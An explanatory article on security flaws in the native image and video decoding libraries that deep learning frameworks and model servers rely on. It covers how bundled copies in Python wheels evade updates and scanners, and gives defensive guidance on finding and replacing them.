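# Security vulnerabilities in the image and video libraries that deep learning frameworks depend on

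## How an uploaded image or video becomes input to a model

A neural network takes arrays of numbers, called tensors, as input. A JPEG or MP4 file holds compressed data, which a decoder must turn into pixels before the network can use it. Deep learning frameworks, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, are software for building and running neural networks. They mostly leave decoding to general-purpose native libraries, which are compiled code, here written in C or C++, that a Python program calls and that runs in the same process. These libraries include OpenCV for general computer vision, FFmpeg for video and audio, libjpeg-turbo for JPEG, and OpenJPEG for the less common JPEG 2000 format. Pillow, the usual Python package for images, also has a compiled core.

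Systems that use these libraries inherit their security flaws, often through copies of a library inside a Python package. A specially made image can crash the program that opens it, and some flaws also let the sender read or change the program's memory or run commands on the machine. The most exposed systems are model servers, which are programs such as vLLM that accept requests over a network, run a model on them and return the result. A model server that accepts images routinely decodes files from strangers.

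### The three layers

*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) divides a typical deep learning application into three layers. The top layer holds the application's logic, the model and the data that training produced. The middle layer is the framework, and the bottom layer contains the components that the framework calls for tasks such as decoding media and reading model files. Application developers work in the top layer and often never see the other two, but a flaw in either affects everything above it.

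Their measurements are out of date. They examined TensorFlow 1.2.1, Caffe 1.0 and Torch7, and the last two have since dropped out of general use. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines of code and 97 dependencies, Torch more than 590,000 lines and 48 dependencies, and Caffe more than 127,000 lines and 137 dependencies. The researchers counted dependencies differently for each framework. For Caffe they used the Linux tool ldd, which lists the shared native libraries that a compiled program loads. For TensorFlow they counted Python modules, and for Torch they counted Lua modules. One Python module can contain several native libraries, so the counts give a sense of scale but can't be used to rank the three frameworks.

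Torch is also an example of how supporting more image formats brings in more native code. Its default package could read only a few formats, so Xiao and colleagues studied a version with OpenCV added, which could also open BMP, GIF and TIFF files.

### From bytes to tensor

A user can send an image to a model server by uploading the file or by supplying a web address from which the server fetches it. Either way, the server ends up with the file's bytes in memory and need not write them to disk. Pillow can open a file-like object that wraps these bytes, and OpenCV provides `imdecode` to read an image from a memory buffer and `imread` to read one from a file.

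The bytes go first to a wrapper, which prepares buffers for a decoder and passes on the decoded pixels. The wrapper must identify the file's format. Pillow recognises more than 30 formats from a file's contents, ignoring its name, according to Pillow's *Image file formats*. OpenCV's image reader also identifies formats by content, according to a copy of its notes distributed by WPILib, a robotics software project. So does the `decode_image` function of torchvision, PyTorch's companion package for vision, according to PyTorch's *[DEPRECATED] Decoding and Encoding images*.

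The sender of a file in effect chooses which decoder the server uses. A server may be intended only for JPEGs, but if it calls Pillow's `Image.open` without restricting the formats, it will also open JPEG 2000 files, Windows icons and BLP files (a texture format from the game World of Warcraft), even if they are named `photo.jpg`. To draw some Encapsulated PostScript files, Pillow also searches the machine for Ghostscript, a separate program.

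Next the wrapper or the decoder reads the header, the part at the start of the file that gives the width, the height and the kind of colour data. When a program opens an image, Pillow reads only the header and leaves the rest until the program needs the pixels. A server can therefore refuse an oversized picture before decompressing it, although the code that parses the header has already processed data from the sender.

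The program then allocates memory for the pixels. The amount follows from the header:

bytes needed = width × height × channels × bytes per channel

A photograph 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, with one byte each for red, green and blue, needs 4,000 × 3,000 × 3 = 36,000,000 bytes of memory. The size declared in a file may not match the data that follows, and some formats declare more than one size. A GIF, for example, declares one size for its "logical screen" and another for each of the smaller rectangles inside it that hold the pixels. Pillow allocates memory for the logical screen and pastes the rectangles into it, so the code must check that each one fits.

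Now the decoder decompresses the data and fills the block. In a common layout the byte for column x, row y and channel c lies at this distance from the start of the block:

offset = y × stride + 3x + c

The stride is the number of bytes from the start of one row to the start of the next, here 12,000. Counting from zero, the bottom right pixel is at x = 3,999 and y = 2,999, and its last channel is at offset 35,999,999, the last byte of the block. If the compressed data contained one more row than the header declared, and the decoder did not check, it would write the extra row's 12,000 bytes into memory that belongs to something else.

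The last step prepares the array for the model. Many image classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers with three channels, so the program shrinks the photograph. It also converts the whole numbers to fractions and puts the channels in the order the model requires. OpenCV stores colours as blue, green, red, while most models take red first. Resizing normally happens after the decoder has produced the full-size picture, so a model's small input size doesn't limit the memory used to decode a large file. Pillow has a draft mode that reduces a JPEG to a half, a quarter or an eighth of its size while loading it, but the application has to enable it.

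For video, the program must first separate the picture and sound streams in the file, then reconstruct each frame as a full image. Decoding expands video much more than photographs. A harmless example clip in PyTorch's *torchcodec 0.17.0* (2026) lasts ten seconds and has 250 frames of 480 by 270 pixels. At its listed bit rate, the clip takes up about 39 kilobytes. The decoded frames take up 97 megabytes, roughly 2,500 times as much.

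### Which library does the decoding

PyTorch's image and video tools changed a good deal in 2026, so older tutorials are out of date. TorchVision dropped its video functions in version 0.26 and directed users to TorchCodec, a newer PyTorch media library. PyTorch promised in that release's notes to keep the image decoders, but it deprecated them in version 0.29 and plans to remove them too. TorchCodec decodes video and audio with the machine's installed copy of FFmpeg, which can be any major version from 4 to 9, so two servers with the same version of TorchCodec may run very different decoding code.

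OpenCV leaves a similar choice open. Its video reader, `VideoCapture`, is a layer over other libraries, and by default OpenCV takes the first backend it finds available. With MMCV, a vision library that many PyTorch projects use, a single setting determines whether the same image bytes go to OpenCV, Pillow, TurboJPEG or tifffile. The name of the framework therefore tells an operator rather little about which decoder is at work. The common paths look like this:

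| What the application calls | What decodes the file | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow, `Image.open` | Pillow's own code, with libjpeg or libjpeg-turbo for JPEG and OpenJPEG for JPEG 2000 | Pillow |
| OpenCV, `imread` and `imdecode` | libjpeg, libpng, libtiff and, in older versions, libjasper for JPEG 2000 | WPILib |
| OpenCV, `VideoCapture` | the first available backend, for example FFmpeg or GStreamer | OpenCV |
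| torchvision, `decode_image` | native decoders, among them libjpeg and libpng | PyTorch |
| TorchCodec, `decode_image` | image decoders that work without FFmpeg | PyTorch |
| TorchCodec, `VideoDecoder` | the machine's copy of FFmpeg | PyTorch |
| TensorFlow 1.2.1 (2017) | TensorFlow's own image and video code, on top of third-party packages | Xiao and colleagues |

GPUs can do part of the decoding. NVIDIA's *NVDEC Video Decoder API Programming Guide* lists the video formats that its decoder handles, from MPEG-1 to AV1, along with a JPEG decoder that splits the work between the GPU and the CPU. Torchvision uses NVIDIA's nvJPEG library to decode JPEGs on a GPU, but PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.io.image* shows that the compressed bytes must be in CPU memory first. TorchCodec still needs a copy of FFmpeg with NVDEC support to decode video on a GPU. NVIDIA's image library nvImageCodec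 also has a CPU backend, and NVIDIA lists libjpeg-turbo, libtiff and OpenCV among the dependencies of its optional extensions. Moving to a GPU changes which code decodes the pixels, but much of the native CPU code remains.

### Why decoders are risky

A buffer is a block of memory that a program sets aside for data, such as the 36 million bytes for the photograph. The heap is the region of memory where a program allocates such blocks while it runs, and blocks with unrelated contents can sit side by side there. If Python code tries to read item 1,001 of a 1,000-item list, Python raises an error. C and C++ don't check this automatically, so if a computed address falls past the end of a block, the program reads or overwrites whatever is there unless the programmer added a check. Writing past the end of a heap block is a heap buffer overflow, and reading outside a block is an out-of-bounds read.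 Both are memory-safety flaws.

A decoder takes many of its buffer sizes and loop lengths from the file it is reading, whereas in most programs the programmer sets them. OSV's *CVE-2026-65918* (2026) describes a function in torchvision's GIF decoder that copied data from the input without limiting the length of the copy. A truncated GIF could make the copy run past the end of the input buffer, which might crash the process or disclose other data from memory. The flaw affects torchvision up to version 0.28.0.

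The label in that title is a CVE, a public identifier for one known security flaw, made up of the year and a serial number, which developers, distributors and scanning tools use to refer to the same bug. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, gives this one a CVSS score of 7.1, which counts as high. CVSS rates severity from 0 to 10 using fixed questions about the attack and the damage. An attacker can exploit this flaw over a network, without an account or any special difficulty. The attack could do serious harm to availability and limited harm to confidentiality, but it would not alter data. The rating assumes that a user does something ordinary, such as opening a file, which a model server that decodes every upload does automatically. The score describes the flaw in general and doesn't reflect how a particular server uses the library.

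Mistakes in decoders are likely because the formats are complicated and some are old. A JPEG 2000 image can consist of tiles at an offset, with several resolutions and quality layers, colour components of different sizes, and data in any of five orders. A decoder has to handle every combination, including those that no camera or editing program produces. The two versions of GIF date from 1987 and 1989, and decoders keep code for old and rarely used features because someone may still have a file that needs them.

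The damage can spread beyond the image because a native library runs inside the process that calls it, with all of that process's privileges. If the process can read the model's weights, other users' requests or database passwords, so can any code that an attacker runs through the decoder. Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Summoning Demons* that memory corruption could let an attacker alter a system's entire table of input features, including entries from other people.

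### Where crafted files enter

Xiao and colleagues named three places where an attacker's file can get into an image recognition system: the inputs to a trained model, the training data, and the model itself.

The most direct route is a request to a running model, since anyone allowed to use the service can send it a file. A system that takes its pictures straight from a built-in camera is less exposed, but Xiao and colleagues warned against relying on this. If the camera sends its pictures to a server, an attacker who works out the protocol can send files to the server without the camera.

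Training data passes through the same kinds of decoder, usually on a different machine. Teams commonly download datasets from outside sources, as the security company Trail of Bits noted in its 2023 review of the object detector YOLOv7 (*Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model*). An attacker who plants a file in such a dataset needs no access to the training machine, but must wait for someone to decode the file and cannot easily tell which library they will use.

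Model files pose a different problem because many use pickle, a Python format for saving objects, and loading a pickle file can run any Python code that its maker put there. The format allows this by design, so an attacker needs no memory error. A downloaded model file also bypasses feature extraction, the stage that includes input parsing. Stevens and colleagues described that stage as the only channel between the outside world and the inside of a machine learning system, which is true of requests and training data but not of model files. Image and video decoders play no part in loading a model, and their flaws matter where a system opens pictures and video from requests or training data.

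## How frameworks inherit flaws through bundled copies

On a Linux server, one operating system update to a shared decoder such as OpenJPEG can fix a flaw for every program that uses it, once those programs restart. Python programs often don't get these fixes. Most Python packages come as wheels, ready-built archives that Python's installer, pip, unpacks into a directory. A wheel with compiled code often includes its own copies of the native libraries it needs. These copies are separate from the operating system's and change only when someone installs a different wheel.

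Developers have good reasons to bundle libraries. Pip can install only Python packages, so it can't fetch OpenJPEG, the JPEG 2000 decoder that Pillow uses, from Ubuntu or Debian, and each distribution offers a different version. Bundling a copy lets `pip install pillow` work on almost any machine, with a version of OpenJPEG that Pillow's developers have tested. It also makes them responsible for delivering OpenJPEG's security fixes.

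### How a native library gets into a wheel

Wheels for Linux usually follow the manylinux standards, which let a wheel rely on a short list of basic system libraries, such as the C library. Developers must put any other native library into the wheel. For Pillow and OpenJPEG, the process goes roughly like this:

1. On a build machine, the developers compile OpenJPEG and then Pillow's extension module, the native file that Python loads when a program imports Pillow. The module contains a list of the library files it needs, including `libopenjp2.so.7`.
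2. A tool called auditwheel reads the list, finds the files and copies them into a directory in the wheel called `pillow.libs`. It adds part of a checksum to each filename, so OpenJPEG's file becomes something like `libopenjp2-1a2b3c4d.so.2.5.4`.
3. Auditwheel edits the module so that it asks for the new filename and looks for it in `pillow.libs`.
4. On the user's machine, pip unpacks the wheel. When a program imports Pillow, the Linux loader, which brings native libraries into a process, follows the edited instructions and loads the bundled copy.

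Even if the machine has its own OpenJPEG in `/usr/lib`, Pillow's module loads a file with a different name from a different directory. An operating system update replaces the file in `/usr/lib` but not the files that pip unpacked, so the program still loads the old copy after a restart.

Static linking, the other common method, copies the library's machine code into the extension module, so there is no separate file to find or replace. OpenCV's Linux wheels use both methods, with FFmpeg included as separate files and several image decoders built into OpenCV's own module.

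Bundled data causes the same trouble as bundled code. In October 2026, software makers stopped trusting a certificate authority whose keys turned out to be insecure. Django News' *Issue 360* (2026) warned that pip always trusts its bundled list of authorities, so removing the authority from the operating system's list would not protect pip.

An application can also include bundled copies that its developers didn't choose. *Visualizing the Python package SBOM data flow* describes a package written purely in Python that depends on a second package, which bundles shared libraries. Anyone who installs the first package also gets the second's native code. Pillow's wheel contains 16 shared libraries, according to PEP 770, a Python standard for recording what a package contains.

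### The OpenJPEG overflow in Pillow

A heap buffer overflow in OpenJPEG shows how long a bundled copy can stay vulnerable. The flaw is in `opj_j2k_read_tile_header`, which reads the header of a tile, one of the rectangles that make up a JPEG 2000 image. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for automatically testing open-source software, detected a single 8-byte write outside the function's block of memory, but that isn't a limit on how much a crafted file could overwrite.

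The public record of the flaw is OSV-2025-219. The copy in GCVE's *osv-2025-219* (2025) rates the severity as high, lists OpenJPEG 2.5.3 and 2.5.4 as affected and identifies the source code change that fixed the flaw. It gives no CVE number.

Every Pillow wheel from version 11.1.0 onward included the flaw, according to a report in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Pillow package* (2026). The flaw comes from OpenJPEG, which the wheels bundle. OpenJPEG's developers had fixed it in their main source code but had never released the fix. The report's title gives the bundled version as 2.5.4 for all of these wheels, but the earliest must have contained 2.5.3, because OpenJPEG 2.5.4 came out months after Pillow 11.1.0. Both versions have the flaw.

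An attacker can reach the flaw without any unusual settings. The application only has to open an image with `Image.open` and load its pixels, whatever the file is named.

The usual advice to install the newest release didn't help here, and would even have been misleading, because OpenJPEG had another memory error at about the same time. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-54874* (2025) describes that error as affecting versions 2.5.1 to 2.5.3, so a developer who checked the CVE list and moved to 2.5.4 would have removed it but kept the overflow. Pillow also published security releases in the meantime, including *12.1.1 (2026-02-11)* (2026) and *12.3.0 (2026-07-01)* (2026), but these dealt with other flaws, so an operator who installed every Pillow update promptly still had the overflow.

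| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Pillow 11.1.0, the first release with an affected OpenJPEG |
| 18 March 2025 | OSV-2025-219 becomes public |
| September 2025 | OpenJPEG 2.5.4, still with the overflow |
| 11 February 2026 at the latest | OpenJPEG's developers repair the source code |
| 11 February 2026 | Pillow 12.1.1, still with the overflow |
| 1 July 2026 | Pillow 12.3.0, still with the overflow |
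| 16 October 2026 | Pillow 13.0.0, apparently the first safe release |

The OSV record identifies the upstream repair but does not give its date. The record was last changed on 11 February 2026, so the repair happened no later than that day. Pillow 13.0.0 therefore came out at least eight months after the repair and about 19 months after the flaw was publicly recorded.

The evidence that Pillow 13.0.0 fixed the flaw is thin. The release date comes from The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026), which focuses on other flaws. According to the summary of TrustList's *Pillow 13.0.0 closes 39 more flaws, two of them rated critical*, the release fixed 39 flaws "besides the bundled OpenJPEG overflow", which implies that it fixed the overflow too, but the summary doesn't explain how.

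Pillow's developers could have fixed the flaw without waiting for an OpenJPEG release, by adding the upstream repair to their copy of 2.5.4 or building a later, unreleased version of the source. They had patched another bundled library, libavif, in Pillow 12.1.1 to make it work with a new version of a video encoder. But to patch someone else's library, developers have to know that the repair exists, check that it works with the older code, and remember to drop it when a new release arrives.

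If Pillow patched its existing copy, the library's version number may still be 2.5.4, so an operator couldn't use it to tell a patched copy from a vulnerable one. The operator would have to check the wheel's build instructions or find the fix in the source Pillow used to build it.

It is unclear how dangerous the flaw was in practice. Ordinary loading could trigger a write outside the buffer, but that doesn't establish that an attacker could use it to run commands. When The Hacker News reported on the release of 13.0.0 on 23 October, it knew of no attacks on any of the flaws that the release fixed. It also quoted an estimate by the security company OX Security that Pillow has about 436 million downloads a month. That isn't a count of machines, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, but Pillow is clearly very widely used.

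### The libwebp flaw of 2023

Package developers can act much faster. In September 2023 they had to replace libwebp, Google's library for WebP images, because of a heap buffer overflow, CVE-2023-4863. WebP's lossless mode uses Huffman codes, which give common values short bit patterns, and the decoder builds lookup tables from a description of the codes in the file. Libwebp allocated enough memory for the tables of any valid code, but a crafted file could describe an invalid code and cause `BuildHuffmanTable` to write past the end of the tables.

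Attackers were already exploiting the libwebp flaw when Google fixed it in Chrome on 11 September 2023. Libwebp 1.3.2 followed within days. According to GitLab, Pillow's wheels before 10.0.1 contained a vulnerable copy of libwebp, and 10.0.1 moved to libwebp 1.3.2. That release came out on 15 September. Imagecodecs, a package for scientific image formats, switched in its 18 September release, and OpenCV's Python package followed in version 4.8.1.78 at the end of the month.

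The delay was four days for libwebp and at least eight months for OpenJPEG. Libwebp's flaw had a CVE number, worldwide publicity, known attacks and an upstream release that developers could drop in. The OpenJPEG overflow had only a database entry and a fix that hadn't been included in any release. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, but the lack of a release made Pillow's work harder.

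Even the well-known flaw caused some confusion in the databases because it briefly had a second number, CVE-2023-5129, which GitLab's entry for Pillow still gives as the main one. That entry is a withdrawn duplicate of another advisory. Someone searching by a single number could easily miss a relevant record.

### When packages sit inside other packages

Pillow sometimes reaches an application through several layers of bundled software. Open WebUI, a web interface for language models, includes Pyodide, a version of Python that runs in web browsers. Pyodide in turn includes Pillow. In 2026 Chainguard, which builds container images, listed a Pillow flaw in its Open WebUI image as awaiting an upstream fix. No Pyodide release had a newer Pillow, so Pyodide would have to publish one and Open WebUI would then have to adopt it.

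A fix for a flaw in an image library such as OpenJPEG might have to go through releases of the library, Pillow, Pyodide and Open WebUI before it reaches Open WebUI's users. A delay in any of these releases holds up the ones that follow. Pyodide normally runs inside the user's browser, so an attack using a crafted image would target the browser's sandbox rather than the server that runs the model.

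Operating system packages can also contain bundled copies, so using only those packages reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For CVE-2025-54874, a flaw in OpenJPEG, Ubuntu lists a medical imaging toolkit and Qt WebEngine, which displays web pages, separately from OpenJPEG. The flaw became public on 5 August 2025. On 1 October, Ubuntu had still not worked out, for several of its releases, whether either package was affected.

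The programming language Julia instead distributes OpenJPEG as a separate package, `OpenJpeg_jll`, which other Julia packages can share. Julia's security advisory *JLSEC-2026-552* could therefore list CVE-2025-54874 directly against the library and give the range of affected versions. One new release of the package can then fix the flaw in all the Julia programs that use it, provided they accept the new version.

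A developer who can't get a repaired library can also switch off the affected format. Next.js, a framework for building websites, did this with AVIF images in August 2026. It resizes images with a package called sharp, which uses the native library libheif to process AVIF. A flaw in libheif could let a stranger run commands on the server with a crafted image. *August 2026 Security Release* (Story, Rahal and Silbermann, 2026) announced versions of Next.js that refused to process AVIF until a repaired libheif reached the framework. Websites temporarily lost AVIF processing, but they were protected without having to wait for updates to libheif and sharp.

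### Why scanners miss bundled copies

Many organisations find vulnerable software with a scanner, which lists the software on a machine or in a container image and looks up each item in databases of known flaws. For a Python package, the scanner typically reads the `METADATA` file that pip leaves next to the installed code.

One OSV entry includes a typical result, a component found in a Chainguard image through the file `pillow-12.2.0.dist-info/METADATA`. Its label is `pkg:pypi/pillow@12.2.0`, which gives the package collection, name and version. The database lists the OpenJPEG overflow under `pkg:generic/openjpeg`, so a scanner that looks up Pillow's label has no way to find it.

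The operating system's inventory also misses these bundled copies, because its package manager has no record of files that pip installed. PEP 770 reports that Syft and Grype, two common scanning tools, detected none of the 16 shared libraries in Pillow's wheel.

A clean scan can give an operator false reassurance. Suppose a container has OpenJPEG as a system package and another copy bundled in Pillow. The scanner reports the system package, the operator updates it, and the warning disappears. If the model server uses Pillow, it still runs the bundled copy, which the update did not change.

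A scanner finds the flaw once someone publishes an advisory for Pillow itself. The person who found the OpenJPEG overflow reported it to Pillow as well as to the OpenJPEG project because Pillow's wheels included the vulnerable file. But every package that bundles the library needs its own advisory, and someone has to know that the package bundles it.

Matching names and versions also produces false alarms. Debian's *CVE-2026-59204* covers a denial-of-service flaw in Pillow's JPEG 2000 code. Debian ignores the flaw in its "bullseye" release because it built that version of Pillow without JPEG 2000 support, but a scanner that checked only the version number would still report it. According to the same entry, Pillow introduced the flaw in version 8.2.0 while fixing two earlier ones, so a newer version of a package can have flaws that an older one lacked.

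Modified copies are even harder to check for a particular flaw, because the upstream version number isn't enough to tell whether the flaw is still present. For example, PDFium, the library that displays PDF files in Chrome, includes its own version of OpenJPEG with a numbered series of patches. Some prevent buffer overflows, and one prevents OpenJPEG from using memory it has already released.

Research on deep learning software can have the same blind spot. Lai, Chen and colleagues studied TensorFlow, PyTorch, OpenCV, Keras and Caffe in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (2024). They searched the US National Vulnerability Database for each framework's name and the projects' code changes for terms such as "overflow" and "out of bounds". After checking the results by hand, they had 3,049 vulnerabilities from before 11 January 2023, including 2,154 in TensorFlow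 and 563 in OpenCV.

A database search for "PyTorch" won't find a flaw that the database lists only under libwebp. Lai and colleagues set out to study the frameworks' own code and development, and they didn't check which native libraries were inside the wheels on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python packages. Their figures therefore can't be used to estimate how many wheels contain a vulnerable decoder. Counting those wheels would require surveying their compiled files, including statically linked code, and checking for patches that leave the version number unchanged.

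### Listing the contents of a wheel

PEP 770, which Python's maintainers accepted in April 2025, reserves a standard directory called `sboms` in a wheel's metadata, where package developers can list the components they have bundled. These lists, called software bills of materials (SBOMs), are machine-readable, so a scanner can look up OpenJPEG separately from Pillow.

The forum discussion *PEP 770* describes three ways an SBOM can get into a wheel. Developers can write one by hand and keep it with the source code, which suits a project like pip that includes other Python packages. The tool that builds the wheel can generate one, or a tool that changes the wheel afterwards can add one. Auditwheel, a tool of the last kind, is the important case here because it copies the native libraries into the wheel.

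In *Record repaired libraries' provenance into wheel with SBOM*, Seth Larson, who wrote PEP 770, proposed that auditwheel record the identity and origin of each library it copies. Larson had already modified auditwheel to do a basic version of this. In the forum thread *SBOMs for Python packages project*, Larson reported that Syft could use the resulting lists, which showed that existing scanners could benefit before any new kind of tool was built.

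Automatic recording works best when the library came from the build machine's package manager, which records the name and version of each file's package. If developers compiled the library themselves, no such record exists, so they have to describe the library manually. Statically linked libraries are even harder to record because auditwheel finds no separate file to copy.

In *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?*, Larson counted more than 300 projects on PyPI that shipped SBOMs in this form by late 2025. That is a small share of PyPI's hundreds of thousands of projects, though most of the others contain no native code and have less need of an SBOM. Auditwheel, manylinux and cibuildwheel (a tool that many projects use to build wheels for several systems) had also adopted the standard.

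Fedora and Red Hat also adopted the practice of including a software bill of materials (SBOM) in Python wheels, mainly to reduce false alarms. Linux distributions often add a security fix to an old version of a package without changing the version number that a scanner checks, so the scanner can report a flaw that has already been fixed. Fedora has written a build command that inserts an SBOM into a finished wheel, but most of its Python packages don't need the command because they use the wheel only as an intermediate step.

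An SBOM may be incomplete. The SBOM shipped with Pillow 12.3.0 lists a small piece of compatibility code copied into Pillow's source and another piece for working with FriBidi, a text layout library. An operator should compare this list with the files in `pillow.libs` before relying on it.

A complete SBOM would have identified the OpenJPEG in Pillow's wheels, but a scanner would also have needed to check the OSS-Fuzz records, which listed the overflow without a CVE number. A warning would have let operators switch off JPEG 2000 or build Pillow themselves while they waited for a repaired wheel.

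### Finding and replacing the copies in a container image

A container image is a packaged set of files from which a server starts its programs. It usually includes a small operating system, Python and the application. The following procedure finds bundled libraries in a container image even if the scanner misses them.

1. Inspect the exact image that is running. The application's list of requirements isn't enough, since it may leave out indirect dependencies or allow several versions. Look for every Python environment in the image, because each can have its own Pillow.
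2. Search the whole file system for the library's name. For OpenJPEG, `find / -name '*openjp2*'` turns up both system copies and those that auditwheel renamed. Directories ending in `.libs` next to Python packages are also worth listing in full.
3. Look for statically linked copies, which a filename search can't find. Packages can often describe their own contents: `python3 -m PIL` prints the versions of the libraries that Pillow uses, and OpenCV's `cv2.getBuildInformation()` lists its decoders and whether the build included its own copy. For other packages, check the build instructions or search the compiled files for the library's function names.
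4. Start the application, have it open one harmless file in each format it accepts, and read `/proc/<process ID>/maps`. Linux lists there the files that the process has loaded, with their full paths. Some libraries load only when the program first needs them, so a list taken straight after startup may be incomplete.
5. Record the package, version and checksum for each copy, and look up the library under its own name as well as the package's. For a flaw like OSV-2025-219, check for the repair itself and not just a higher version number.
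6. Install a repaired version of the package that owns the copy, fix that version in the requirements, and rebuild the image. Updating a running container by hand isn't enough, because the next container will start from the old image.
7. Restart every process that used the old image, then repeat steps 2 to 4 on the new one. A running process keeps the library it has already loaded even after someone replaces the file.

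If no patched wheel exists, an operator can compile the package against the operating system's library. For Pillow, the option `--no-binary pillow` makes pip build it from source. The resulting build uses the system's OpenJPEG and picks up later system updates after a restart. The operator must first check that the system's copy contains the fix and install the other libraries Pillow needs. Installing the distribution's own Pillow package is simpler, but that package may be older or support fewer formats.

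Replacing only the library file inside `pillow.libs` is risky. The new file must provide the same functions and data layouts that Pillow's module uses, or the program may crash or corrupt memory in new ways. The package's version number would stay the same, so a scanner or the next administrator would miss the change. Reinstalling the same wheel with pip would restore the old file.

One process can contain several copies of the same library. A program that reads ordinary photographs, medical scans and PDF files might load Pillow, pydicom's *pylibjpeg-openjpeg* and a package built on PDFium, each with its own copy of OpenJPEG, which decodes JPEG 2000 images. Another program in the same container might use the system's copy.

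| Copy of OpenJPEG | Where to look | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system's | the system library directories | a system update |
| Pillow's | `pillow.libs` | a new Pillow wheel |
| pylibjpeg-openjpeg's | the package's compiled module | a new wheel of that package |
| PDFium's | the PDFium library file | a new PDFium build, then a new wheel of the package that includes it |

The copies can run side by side because auditwheel gives each library file a distinctive name and Python normally keeps the functions loaded by different extension modules separate. Pillow and the PDF package each call their own copy, so installing a new Pillow wheel protects the photographs but not JPEG 2000 images inside PDF files. The operator has to find which package opens each kind of upload and replace the copy that package uses.

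## Memory errors in decoders: writing and reading outside the buffer

Most memory errors in image decoders occur because one piece of code allocates a buffer and another fills or reads it using a different figure for its size. In the libwebp flaw of 2023, for example, the library allocated only enough memory for valid tables and then built tables from invalid data. A similar mismatch caused a JPEG 2000 overflow that put vLLM servers at risk, in which the colour channels differed in size.

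If the second figure is larger, the program goes past the end of the buffer. A write there replaces neighbouring data, such as another image, the program's own records or the allocator's record of which blocks are free. The program often crashes soon afterwards, when it uses the damaged data. An attacker with enough control over the write may be able to replace an address that the program is about to jump to, and so choose the code that runs next. A read past the end can copy neighbouring data into the picture, although it changes nothing in memory.

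Many of the cases below come from Pillow because its developers published detailed advisories on dozens of flaws in 2026. That doesn't mean Pillow is less safe than libraries with fewer published details.

### Lengths that come from the file

Some BMP images contain a palette, a table of colours, and each pixel is stored as the number of an entry in that table. OpenCV allocated a 1,024-byte buffer for the palette, enough for 256 entries of four bytes each. The `readHeader` function copied in as many entries as the file's header specified, without checking that they would fit. A header specifying 300 entries would have made it copy 1,200 bytes, 176 more than the buffer could hold.

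Xiao and colleagues found this flaw in 2017 and used it to write to memory locations of their choice. They gave a crafted picture to an image classification program that came with Caffe and opened a remote shell, a connection for typing commands on another machine. They don't say which protections the machine had switched on, so it is hard to judge how much more work it would have taken to attack a hardened server. They also list eleven CVEs in OpenCV without saying which one covers the palette.

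A similar flaw in libheif, which handles HEIF and AVIF images, became public in May 2026. A HEIF file can include a mask, an extra greyscale image stored with the main one. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-32741* (2026), libheif sized the mask's buffer from the declared dimensions but used another field in the file to decide how many bytes to copy. A mask of 64 by 64 pixels, with one byte per pixel, needs 4,096 bytes. If the file supplied 10,000 bytes of mask data, libheif would copy all of them and write 5,904 bytes past the end of a buffer that size. The flaw did not depend on unusual settings or plugins, and libheif 1.22.0 fixed it.

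The bad length can also come from input other than an image. Pillow 11.2.1 introduced an overflow in the functions that draw lines and polygons from a list of coordinates. If the list contained other lists, Pillow unpacked those too and ran past the end of the buffer. Pillow's *12.2.0* (2026) release notes describe the fix, which requires exactly two numbers for each point. A labelling service that draws polygons from a user's JSON request could have passed such a list to Pillow.

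### Sizes that wrap around

C and C++ programs usually store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits. A signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If a calculation gives a larger result, the program typically keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which amounts to subtracting 4,294,967,296 until the number fits. A huge size can therefore come out small or negative.

Pillow's rank filters had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-59197. The best-known rank filter is the median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it. Pixels at the edge have too few neighbours, so Pillow first adds a margin about half as wide as the filter on every side. For a picture three pixels wide and a margin of 2,147,483,647, the new width should be:

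3 + 2 × 2,147,483,647 = 4,294,967,297

Subtracting 4,294,967,296 leaves a width of 1. The height of a picture three pixels high also wraps to 1, so Pillow allocates one byte, enough for a single greyscale pixel. It then starts to fill in a margin of more than two billion pixels.

In a test with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program at its first memory error, the first stray write landed immediately after that one byte. The advisory, which the package database DepScope reproduces, also explains that an attacker can influence the stray value because Pillow copies it from the border of the picture. The attacker can't choose the address, however, because the writes continue in sequence from the end of the block.

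The number that wraps comes from the filter's size, which the program calling Pillow chooses. A model server that always uses a three-pixel median filter is therefore safe from this flaw, whatever people upload. A photo-editing service that takes the filter size from a request could be vulnerable, because Pillow enlarged the picture before checking that size. Pillow 12.3.0 fixed the flaw.

The same release fixed CVE-2026-59199, in the functions that crop and paste pictures. Coordinates close to the 32-bit limit could make Pillow write before the start of the destination row. According to GitLab, for a source picture W pixels wide with four bytes per pixel, Pillow wrote 4 × W bytes, starting 4 × W bytes too early. The attacker controls the contents of those bytes. A vision service that crops pictures to a box supplied by the client needs to check the box's coordinates as well as the file.

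### A fix with its own overflow

Pillow divides the work of decoding an image into tiles, each with a position and a size. For PSD files, Adobe Photoshop's format, it gets the tile positions from the file, and versions from 10.3.0 onward failed to reject negative ones. In a picture with three bytes per pixel, a tile that starts at x = −10 on the top row begins 3 × 10 = 30 bytes before the start of the buffer.

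This flaw, CVE-2026-25990, involved no integer overflow. According to Pillow's *12.1.1* release notes, the fix was to check for negative positions and raise an error. The new checks also had to make sure that each tile ended inside the picture, and for that they added its position to its size. The sum could wrap. Suppose a picture is 1,000 pixels wide, and a tile has a horizontal position of 2,147,483,000 and a width of 1,000:

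2,147,483,000 + 1,000 = 2,147,484,000

The sum overflows a signed 32-bit integer and becomes −2,147,483,296. That is less than the picture's width of 1,000, so the tile passes a check that the sum doesn't exceed the width, and the decoder can write far outside the buffer.

The second flaw received its own number, CVE-2026-42311. OSV's *GHSA-pwv6-vv43-88gr* (2026) explains that the new fix avoids adding the values before comparing them. One safe method is to subtract the tile's width from the picture's width and compare the result with the position. In the example, the result is 0, and the position, 2,147,483,000, is larger, so the program rejects the tile.

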